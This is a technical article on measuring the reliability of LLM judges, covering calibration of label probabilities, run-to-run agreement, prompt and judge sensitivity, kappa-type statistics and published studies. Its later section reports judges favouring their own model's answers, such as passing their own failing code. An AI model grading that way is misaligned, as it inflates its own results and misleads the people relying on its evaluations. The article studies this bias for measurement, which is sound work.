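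Turning reasoning off can make token probabilities available. A user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that both models returned them with reasoning effort set to "none", but returned an empty list once the user enforced a JSON schema. With these models, a developer may have to choose between a guaranteed valid label and the label's probability. A prompt that asks for a single letter and no JSON avoids the conflict.

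This workaround requires a model that can run with reasoning turned off. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 still can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists efforts from "low" to "max" for that newer model, so if the restriction on reasoning models still applies, sampling is the only way to estimate its label probabilities. A developer can check whether the restriction applies with one test request before building a scorer.

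### Whether the probabilities mean what they seem to

Label probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the labels are right. Among submissions where the judge gives A a probability of 0.8, people should grade about 80% A. Calculating the expected score doesn't ensure that the probabilities are calibrated, and biases toward a letter or a position affect the score directly. In the earlier password example, the judge's estimates of how well A, B and C fit were 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, which give an expected score of 0.625. Its bias toward A changed the probabilities to 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11 and raised the score to 0.70.

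Overconfidence can also reverse a ranking. Suppose A, B and C score 1, 0.5 and 0, and their calibrated probabilities are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 for one answer and 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05 for another. The expected scores are 0.55 and 0.575. An overconfident judge might in effect square the probabilities and rescale them, as a temperature of 0.5 does. The scores then become 0.61 and 0.53, so the first answer leads. This can't happen with only two categories, because squaring and rescaling never changes which of two submissions has the higher probability of "yes".

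JudgeMoE provides little evidence on calibration. Its final scores were closer to human scores than those of the single judges and fixed pools, with an average calibration error of 0.059 against 0.179–0.221. But Liu, James and colleagues point out that this result concerns the combined score after training on human data and doesn't establish that the judges' label probabilities are calibrated. They also suggest the judges may be underconfident as a group, since the pool did best with a temperature below 1, which sharpens the probabilities. This is very weak evidence, because the average correlation was 0.3832 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.3828 at 1.

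A developer with a few hundred human grades can check calibration by sorting the submissions into groups by p(A) and comparing each group's average p(A) with the share that people graded A. If the groups with the highest p(A) have far fewer human A's than the probabilities imply, the expected scores for those submissions are too high, though the ranking may still be useful.

Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, the expected score depends on the choice scores, which are a value judgment. If a B is worth m, the two submissions at the start score 0.45 + 0.40m and 0.55 + 0.05m. The first scores higher only when m is above about 0.29.

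Switching to expected scores also makes the exact pass threshold matter. With a threshold of 0.7, both submissions pass on their labels but fail on their expected scores of 0.65 and 0.575. A developer can keep the old pass rule by applying it to the label and using the expected score only for ranking.

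## Whether repeated runs and different judges return the same category

A submission's grade can change when the software samples a different token, someone edits the prompt, or a different model does the grading. Sampling affects each submission separately, so its effects largely cancel out in the mean grade. A new prompt or judge can push many grades in the same direction, and grading more submissions doesn't remove that error.

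### How often two runs match

Suppose a judge gives a submission an A with probability 0.80, a B with probability 0.15 and a C with probability 0.05. Two runs agree if both return A, both return B or both return C:

P(two runs agree) = 0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665

For three runs, the probability that all of them return the same category is the sum of the cubed category probabilities, which is 0.516. So a judge that chooses A four times out of five returns the same category in all three runs only about half the time.

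With A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = 0, the average score is 0.875. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average:

variance = (0.80 × 1² + 0.15 × 0.5² + 0.05 × 0²) − 0.875² = 0.072

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.27. Averaging n independent grades divides it by √n:

| What the developer reports | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| One grade | 0.27 |
| The average of five runs on one submission | 0.12 |
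| The mean of 200 such submissions, each graded once | 0.019 |

A dashboard could show 0.87 on Monday and 0.88 on Tuesday for the same 200 answers, even though about a third of the individual grades had changed. The mean is good enough to track a chatbot's quality, but single grades are a poor basis for comparing individual answers.

If two chatbots each have 200 answers like these, the standard deviation of the difference between their means is 0.027, so a lead of 0.03 could easily come from random variation in the judge's grades alone. These figures cover only regrading of the same answers. A new set of 200 questions would add variation that repeated grading can't reduce.

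A developer who can make 1,000 calls and wants an accurate mean should therefore grade 1,000 submissions once instead of 200 submissions five times. If the submissions' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the mean is 0.013 with the first plan and 0.023 with the second. Repeated runs are worthwhile when individual grades matter. In the example, a majority vote of three runs returns A 90% of the time, and two such votes agree about 81% of the time, compared with 66.5% for two single runs.

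### Agreement beyond chance

A judge that ignored the text and drew every grade at random with the probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 would also agree with itself 66.5% of the time. The usual correction for this is *Krippendorff's alpha*, which resembles Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two sets of grades:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is how often two runs differ on the same submission, and the expected disagreement is how often two grades drawn at random from the whole pool differ. For the judge that ignores the text, both are 0.335, so alpha is 0. Suppose instead that the judge favours A for a third of the submissions, B for another third and C for the rest, choosing the favoured grade with probability 0.80, and that the three grades are equally common overall. Two runs still agree 66.5% of the time, but the expected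 disagreement is now 0.667, so alpha is 0.50. Researchers commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.80.

Alpha can also be low even when a judge is consistent. If 98% of all grades are A's, the rest are B's, and two runs match 98% of the time, alpha is 0.49. A developer should therefore report the percentage of matching grades alongside alpha. For ordered grades, a version of alpha gives more weight to a disagreement between A and C than to one between A and B.

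*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured alpha for three open-weight judges. Each judge graded everything three times with the same prompt at a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the judge decided whether each of about 5,200 summaries was consistent with its source. In another, it chose the better conversation in each of 761 pairs or declared a tie. The last three columns give each judge's accuracy on the summaries, which is the average of its accuracy on the consistent ones and its accuracy on the inconsistent ones, so guessing would score 50%.

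| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | One run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Qwen3 was both the most repeatable and the most accurate judge, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversation pairs. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 repeated their ratings fairly well for coherence and consistency but very poorly for fluency. If most of the summaries were fluent, the fluency ratings would have varied little, which alone would lower alpha.

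Adding ten graded samples to the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or doing both changed alpha by less than 0.02 for every judge. Two of the three judges reason by default, which may explain why asking them to reason made little difference.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off hurts accuracy, but their results support this only weakly. Accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in an average run with sampling, while accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 2.1 points. There is stronger evidence for using the majority vote, which was 1.4 to 3.0 points more accurate than the version without sampling but takes three times as many calls.

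### Why temperature zero doesn't settle it

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so every run in the example should return A. This removes most of the variation, but some remains because the probabilities can differ slightly between runs. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order of addition can depend on the hardware and on how many customers' requests the provider's servers process together in a batch.

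A tiny difference in token probabilities between runs matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, so it won't reverse a lead of 0.80 to 0.15. But a judge that writes 150 tokens of reasoning could meet a near tie at any of them, and one changed token can change the rest of the reasoning. A judge that writes only a letter should therefore return the same category more consistently at temperature zero than one that reasons first. Results can also change if a provider sends requests to different systems or updates the model without changing its name.

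Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting. Providers seldom explain why, but a likely reason is that developers train these models on reasoning sampled with some randomness, and always taking the most likely token can make a long chain of thought repeat itself. A testing framework may drop the setting and continue the run, as Inspect does with OpenAI's reasoning models, so "temperature: 0" in a configuration file may have no effect.

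Two 2026 studies measured how much a judge's output still varies between repeated runs at temperature zero. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that compares 39 language models for use in German public administration. Its judge is GPT-4o mini, now an old model, run at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The study tested the judge by having it score 200 outputs per task ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 1.

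The score for a single output still varied across the ten runs, with a standard deviation that averaged 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric. The mean over all 200 outputs was much steadier, with 95% intervals between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. This is roughly what the square-root rule predicts, since a standard deviation of 0.05 spread over 200 outputs gives an interval about 0.014 wide. The mean is therefore precise enough to separate good models from bad ones. But neighbours in the ranking often differ by no more than the width of the interval, so Dalerci and colleagues advise readers to treat the ranking as a set of broad tiers.

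### Picking the best of several versions

Choosing between versions of the same output is harder for a judge than giving a reliable mean over 200 outputs. Kim (2026) tested this harder task in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted a picture of a table into HTML, the code behind web pages. The same model then scored the result from 0 to 100, listed its errors and revised it, repeating these steps until there were eight versions. Kim used a fixed formula to compare each version with the correct table, and so knew which versions were better.

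In the repeat test, the judge scored all eight versions of 39 tables (312 cases) three times each at temperature zero. All three scores were identical in 214 cases (68.6%). The gap between the highest and lowest score was usually small, averaging 2.6 points, but it reached 25 in one case.

Even that was enough to change which version won. The same versions ranked first in all three runs for only 16 of the 39 tables. When Kim broke ties by taking the earliest version, the choice was the same for 25 tables. The next table shows how this affected quality, where 100% means the judge always found the best version and 0% means its choices were on average no better than keeping the first.

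| Scoring run | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|
| Original scores | −42.2% |
| Repeat 1 | −30.5% |
| Repeat 2 | −5.5% |
| Repeat 3 | −7.1% |

Every run did worse than keeping the first version, but the damage could look severe or negligible depending on the run. Kim's requests went to two Google systems that, according to the logs, ran the same model version. Using two systems may have caused some of the variation, but Kim couldn't confirm it.

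The figures for which version won overstate the problem, because many of the versions were identical and choosing one copy over another makes no difference. Across the full set of 476 tables, the eight versions contained only 3.3 different outputs on average. In another test, Kim had the judge compare versions in knockout tournaments and repeated the tournaments with four random seeds. All four ended with the same version number for 20.5% of the tables, but with the same HTML for 79.5%. The percentages in the table above don't have this flaw, since identical copies have identical quality.

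Running the judge more often would have made the scores more consistent without making the choices much better. Within a table, the scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.10 with real quality. The judge used only 12 values on its scale of 0 to 100 and gave 95 or more to about 80% of the outputs, so it behaved much like a scorer with a few categories. Nearly half of the pairs of different versions received the same score. An A/B/C scorer would produce even more ties, and it is unsuitable for choosing between drafts that deserve the same letter.

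### Small edits to the prompt

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether small edits to a judge's prompt change its grades. Seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, each graded with the original prompt and three altered versions. One had typos in five important words, one had three extra line breaks, and one had synonyms for five verbs and adjectives.

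Item response theory comes from educational testing. It uses the same set of exam answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the submission takes the student's place and each wording of the prompt takes the place of a question. The model is

P(grade k or better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b_k)))

The submission's quality, θ, is the same for every wording, but each wording has its own thresholds b_k and its own parameter a. The threshold b_k is the quality at which a submission has an even chance of getting grade k or better, and a sets how sharply the grades change with quality.

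Suppose a = 2, the threshold for B is −1 and the threshold for A is 0.5. A submission with θ = 0.5 then gets an A with probability 0.50, a B with 0.45 and a C with 0.05. If a typo in the prompt raises the threshold for A to 0.8, the probability of an A falls to 0.35 and the probability of a B rises to 0.60. In the model, this change comes from the prompt, since the submission's quality is the same.

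Choi and colleagues derive two measures from this. The first is *prompt consistency*. For each wording, they group the submissions by grade and calculate how much θ varies within the groups, on average. They then divide the standard deviation of this figure across the four wordings by its mean. A result of 0 means that the groups are equally tight under every wording, and Choi and colleagues accept anything up to 0.10. The second measure is *marginal reliability*:

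reliability = (variance of the estimated θ) / (variance of the estimated θ + average squared uncertainty)

If the estimates vary a lot between submissions and each one is precise, reliability is close to 1. They accept 0.70 or more.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o came close on news summaries, with a prompt consistency of 0.05 or 0.06 on three of the four criteria, but it scored 0.29 on coherence. Judges that rated pictures were far more sensitive to the wording (0.16 to 1.32), though their reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96). Reliability was lowest, at 0.34 to 0.53, on the yes-or-no criterion of whether a line of dialogue was understandable. The two-point scale can't fully explain this, because every judge reached about 0.70 on another yes-or-no criterion for the same dialogues.

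Choi and colleagues also tried more detailed instructions in the dialogue prompts, which made most combinations of judge and criterion less sensitive to wording. In their table, adding chain of thought to the detailed prompt helped in 12 of the 35 combinations and hurt in 22, although they credit it with a further improvement. Llama 4 Maverick improved on four of five criteria, while GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Qwen3 judge got worse on all five. Widening the scale from three points to five raised reliability, partly because a grade out of five carries more information about θ than a grade out of three, even if the judge reads the text no better.

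Both measures have limitations. Suppose an edited prompt makes the judge stricter, so that every 5 becomes a 4, every 4 a 3 and every 3 a 2. The groups still contain the same submissions, so prompt consistency is a perfect 0, even though every grade has dropped by one point. The four wordings don't include a second run of the original, so some of the measured sensitivity may be ordinary variation between runs. Since θ comes from the judge's own grades, a judge that always rewarded long answers could score very well on reliability.

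For most developers, a simpler test is better: grading about a hundred submissions twice with the current prompt and once with the edited one. If 12% of the grades change between identical runs and 14% change after the edit, the edit probably had little effect. It also helps to compare the mean grades from the two prompts, because a few changes matter more when they all go in the same direction.

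### A different judge

Replacing the judge usually changes the scores more than rerunning it. Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 score the same 200 outputs on each metric. The standard deviation between the three judges was 0.100 to 0.221, compared with 0.043 to 0.054 between runs of GPT-4o mini. The variance between judges was therefore roughly 5 to 17 times larger. The paper describes it as 2–4 times larger, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations.

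Alpha across the three judges was 0.68 for the factual correctness of short answers and 0.55 for that of summaries, where accuracy is more open to dispute. The metric with the lowest agreement had an alpha of 0.42. The judges disagreed partly because some were stricter than others. On faithfulness, which is whether an answer sticks to its source, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score on 90% of the outputs where the judges differed most. But the judges also ranked the outputs differently, so adding a constant to GPT-4o mini's scores wouldn't have removed the disagreement.

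In the disputed cases, GPT-4o mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link outright, even when the answer matched the reference exactly. Llama accepted answers that could be inferred from the source. Both readings of "faithful" are reasonable, and a category description that specified whether inference counts would have prevented many of these disagreements.

A team that switched from GPT-4o mini to Mistral Large 3 would see its faithfulness score rise by 0.075 even if its answers had not changed. That is about five times the width of the interval for repeated runs. When a team changes judges, even to a newer version of the same model, both judges should therefore grade the same submissions for an initial period. The team should then either regrade the old submissions with the new judge or show a visible break in the chart.

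Different judges can also choose the same category almost every time. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin et al., 2026) studied whether models stop reasoning when told to. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each read what a model wrote before its final answer and chose one of five labels: generic or off-topic, paraphrase of the question, relevant but without inference, explicit reasoning, or unclear. The two judges gave the same label to 96.92% of 572,645 outputs.

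Part of that agreement is automatic, because when a model wrote nothing before its answer, the software recorded "no reasoning" without calling either judge. In a sample of 600 outputs that people also labelled, 198 had nothing before the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human labels on 95.5% of the whole sample, but on only about 93% of the texts it judged. If a third of the full set also had nothing before the answer, the two judges would agree on about 95% of the texts they judged.

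In some of the remaining cases, both judges put nearly every output in the same category. On open-ended mathematics problems with the reasoning mode switched off, GPT-5.5 found explicit reasoning in 99.69% of the outputs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 98.55%. Two judges that chose "reasoning" at random at those rates would agree 98% of the time. Multiple-choice questions were a better test because the rates were 45.57% for GPT-5.5 and 40.73% for Claude Opus 4.8, so the judges must have disagreed on at least 4.8% of the outputs.

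The task was also well suited to a judge. The prompt listed what counts as reasoning, such as a computation, a comparison or the elimination of an option, and the judge only had to find and quote one such step, whether or not it was any good. People found this easy too, with an alpha of 0.87 among five annotators on the texts that weren't empty. The judges in the German benchmark had a vaguer question and were mostly older models, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the question and how much from the models.

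## Whether the categories agree with human judgment

A judge that returns the same category on every run can still be wrong. If it misapplies a category description once, it will probably do so again on the next run, so finding the error requires comparing its choices with grades from people, not with its own choices from other runs.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured consistency and accuracy on the same 300 answers, all from a small GPT-2 model. Nine people rated each answer from 0 to 100, and two small LLM judges rated each one three times.

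| Judge | All three scores identical | Correlation with people | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points | +23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points | +9.5 points |

Llama repeated its own ratings more often than Qwen but agreed with people less, mainly because it was far too generous. The people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, unusually high for this kind of task, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the gap. Both judges are old and small, and the answers they rated were so weak that they probably varied little in quality, so we can infer little about current judges from the correlations.

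Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found the same split in *Reliability without Validity*, a larger test of judges that compare two answers. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992, the highest in the study, but favoured the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

### What each statistic measures

Several statistics compare a judge with people, and they answer different questions.

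| Statistic | Question |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often does the judge choose the same category as a person? |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does the agreement exceed what the category frequencies would produce by chance? |
| Weighted kappa | The same, but how far apart are the categories when they differ? |
| Rank correlation | Does the judge put the submissions in the same order as people do? |
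| Difference in means | Is the judge too harsh or too generous overall? |

Kappa is

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of submissions on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a person and a judge each grade the same 100 submissions A or C:

| | Judge: A | Judge: C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: A | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Person: C | 5 | 5 | 10 |
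| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the person agree on 90 of the 100 items. But each gives an A 90% of the time, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The low value reflects a real problem, because the judge found only five of the ten items the person marked C. A judge that gave everything an A would also agree with the person 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

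In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge and the researchers agreed on 102 of 105 responses, but kappa was 0 because the judge called every response faithful and missed all three inaccuracies the researchers had found.

Percent agreement can also make a useful judge look worse than a useless one. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), experts gave 86% of 1,600 summaries a 5 out of 5 for fluency, so a judge that gave every summary a 5 would agree with them 86% of the time. Gemma 3 agreed only 13% of the time because it was harsher, but its scores still had a modest rank correlation with the experts' (0.251).

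Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa depends on how common each category is. Suppose the judge in the table still misses half of the C's and misgrades one A in 18, but only 1% of new submissions deserve a C. Agreement rises to 94% and kappa falls to 0.13. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa. With two categories, PABAK is 2 × p_o − 1, which is 0.80 for the original table. But a judge that gives every submission an A would also score 0.80 there, so PABAK doesn't reveal the failure that kappa detects. It is safer to publish the whole table.

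Weighted kappa is useful when the categories have an order. The usual version squares the distance between categories, so confusing A with C counts four times as much as confusing A with B:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared distance) / (mean squared distance expected by chance)

Suppose a person and a judge agree on 30 A's, 30 B's and 30 C's and differ on ten other submissions. If all ten disagreements are between A and B, split evenly in both directions, plain kappa is 0.85 and weighted kappa is 0.92. If all ten are between A and C, split the same way, plain kappa is still 0.85, but weighted kappa is 0.71. The five factuality categories have no fixed order, so neither weighted kappa nor rank correlation makes sense for them.

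Correlation does not reveal that a judge is uniformly too harsh. Suppose people give 60 A's and 40 B's, and the judge rates every A as a B and every B as a C. The rank correlation is 1, but the agreement is 0%. With the usual scores of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, the mean is 0.80 for the people and 0.30 for the judge.

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human annotator scored 73 claims from 1 to 5. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.51, but they matched exactly only 19% of the time. For one of the three systems tested, the annotator's mean score was 2.71 and Claude's was 4.42. Both put the three systems in the same order, so Claude's scores would have been good enough to rank the systems, but badly wrong for deciding whether a system met a threshold score.

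### Twelve judges grade essays

In educational testing, *severity* is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than others would give the same work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measures it in an August 2026 audit. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting data, though no outside party confirmed when.

The main dataset was 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with scores from 0 to 1,000 across five competencies. The second was 1,400 English essays in four sets, and each essay had scores from two trained raters. The judges were six Claude models, three Amazon Nova models, two Llama models and Qwen3 32B, and each scored every essay three times. The newest, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, date from February 2026. The table shows results for five of the twelve judges on the Portuguese essays.

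| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most and least severe judges were 219 points apart, more than one 40-point step on each of the five competencies, but all twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but scored essays 147 points too low.

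On the English essays, all the judges were harsher than the trained raters on every set. The harshest and mildest judges differed by 15–33% of the score range, while the two trained raters differed by 1% or less. Part of this contrast comes from comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people, but after Sunkavalli adjusted for this, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters.

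Severity matters most when a score decides an outcome, such as whether an essay passes. In one set of English essays with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, 66% of all the essays passed with a trained rater but failed with the median judge. The other trained rater failed 4% of all the essays after the first had passed them.

The judges' harshness also varied with essay quality. On the Portuguese set, judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this pattern is an artefact, because people marked some of the lowest-scoring essays too low by mistake. Sunkavalli repeated the test on the English essays, sorting them by one rater's score and comparing the judges' scores with the other's. The pattern held in two sets, was absent in a third and reversed in the fourth.

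The audit also looked for a *halo effect*, in which an overall impression of an essay influences every sub-score. In the planned comparison, judges appeared to have a stronger halo than trained raters, but the two groups had scored different exams. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same English essays, no judge had a stronger halo than the more affected of the two raters. Sunkavalli therefore leaves open whether judges have a stronger halo than raters. Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the median effect in six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

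Temperature had little influence on severity. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 moved the average score by at most 9 points, although it removed 38–100% of the variation between repeated runs. Changing the model version mattered much more:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
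| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

In four of the five cases, agreement with people changed along with severity, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same. The provider also cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 halfway through the study, so only eleven judges scored the English essays.

Finally, for each English set, Sunkavalli compared the best judge's typical error (the root mean square) with the typical gap between the two trained raters.

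| Essay set | Best judge | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The best judge, Qwen3 32B, won on only one of the four sets. That win is weak evidence because the margin was small and Qwen3 32B was picked as the best of eleven judges after the results were known. Averaging more runs wouldn't have helped much, since it makes a score more stable without moving it closer to the human score.

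The judges had to answer within 100 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The Portuguese scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their raters. The exact offsets won't carry over to another scorer. On the English essays, just rewording the rubric put the judges in a very different order from harshest to mildest.

### When ten runs agree

One way to catch wrong grades is to run the judge several times and send the uncertain cases to a person. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with Qwen 2.5 72B, a 2024 model. The model graded school students' short science answers using a reference answer and a rubric, with two, three or five categories. Accuracy fell from 76% with two categories to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

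With five categories, the judge graded more leniently than the humans did. Its most common error was confusing "correct" with "partially correct", and it often gave partial credit to irrelevant answers.

Deng and colleagues then ran the judge ten times per answer and kept a grade only if enough runs agreed. Coverage is the share of answers whose grades they kept.

| Categories | Agreement required | Coverage | Accuracy of the grades kept |
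|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five | 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With ten runs, a 95% threshold requires all ten to agree, so more than a third of the unanimous grades on the five-category scale were wrong. The figures imply that about 53% of the grades removed by the stricter threshold were still right, so people would have had to regrade 39% of all the answers to raise accuracy by 5 points. Disagreement between runs is a reasonable way to choose which submissions to check first, but unanimous grades still need checking.

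### Results with current judges

Some recent judges agree closely with people. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers from four leading models into three categories. It matched human annotators on 90.1–93.4% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.815 to 0.877, and ranked the four models in the same order as they did. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, reports a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts across ten studies. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because researchers whose judge did badly have less reason to publish the result.

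Newer judges have improved more on some kinds of grading than on others. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct, and on MT-Bench, where experts said which answer they preferred. The figures are kappas.

| Judge | Released | Correctness (JudgeBench) | Preference (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.309 | 0.451 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.606 | 0.457 |
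| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.841 | 0.511 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.875 | 0.489 |

Over two years, judges improved greatly at assessing correctness but hardly at all at assessing preference. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on preference and second to last on correctness, so a judge's rank on a public benchmark is a poor guide to its performance on a different task.

The study's main finding is less solid. Norman and colleagues report that percent agreement on MT-Bench is 34–41 points higher than kappa and attribute the gap to chance agreement. But with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, well above the best judge's 0.51. Much of the gap probably arises because their percentage excludes pairs that people called ties, while kappa includes them.

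*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows the effect of the question more directly, because the rubric changed while the items, the five judges and the three people stayed the same. For task quality, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. For two more subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66% as high. The judges still agreed with one another on those two rubrics, so comparing one judge with another does not replace comparing it with people.

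### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also be biased toward text from its own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The measure of self-preference for an answer is

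bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model's own judge)

Rank 1 is best, so a positive value means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Because every judge ranks the same answer, a model doesn't count as biased just for writing good answers.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the rubric hardly changed the average. Revealing the models' names lowered it by only 0.09 places, so hiding them does little to prevent the bias.

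The results were more mixed when judges gave scores, a task closer to choosing A, B or C. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower. Terra still ranked its own answers above 94% of the competing ones, so it seems to grade harshly in general but less harshly when grading its own answers. Comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with other judges' scores therefore doesn't separate severity from self-preference.

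The doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody knows yet whether the judges or their outside panels were closer to expert opinion. A model that favors a certain treatment will recommend it when answering and give higher ratings to answers that recommend it when judging, which would look the same as a bias toward its own style.

Tasks with a checkable answer avoid this problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges give yes-or-no verdicts on criteria that a program can verify, such as whether code passes a test. When code failed a criterion, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass it by mistake if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. The ratio is large partly because GPT-5 made few errors, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On a set of formatting instructions, only two of the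 twelve judges had a clear bias. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two outputs than when they graded one at a time.

Some apparent self-preference may not be favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may answer it wrongly and then, as the judge, miss errors in any model's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' votes on their own wrong answers with their votes on another model's wrong answers. With that baseline, only 51% of the examples from earlier studies remained statistically significant. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also found that much of stronger models' self-preference was deserved, and that long reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful part.

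A judge that misses its own mistakes inflates its own model's score, whatever the cause. The size of the effect varies. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6 Sol overstated its own success rate by 2.0 percentage points and those of the other three models by 0.9 to 1.5, a difference that hardly matters. Pombal and colleagues found distortions of up to 10 points on a medical benchmark, enough to change the ranking of leading models. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than any of the systems being compared.

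### When people disagree

People disagree with one another too, so it seems unfair to expect a judge to match them perfectly. *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning, treats the agreement between experts as the ceiling for a judge. Pairs of experts had an average kappa of only 0.43. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa with the experts was 0.427 and Claude Opus 5's was 0.339.

Agreement between two people isn't really a ceiling, though. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer and each person finds it 80% of the time, independently of the others:

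- Two people agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.
- A perfect judge matches one person 80% of the time and the majority of three people 90% of the time.
- A judge that is exactly as good as one person matches the majority of three 74% of the time.

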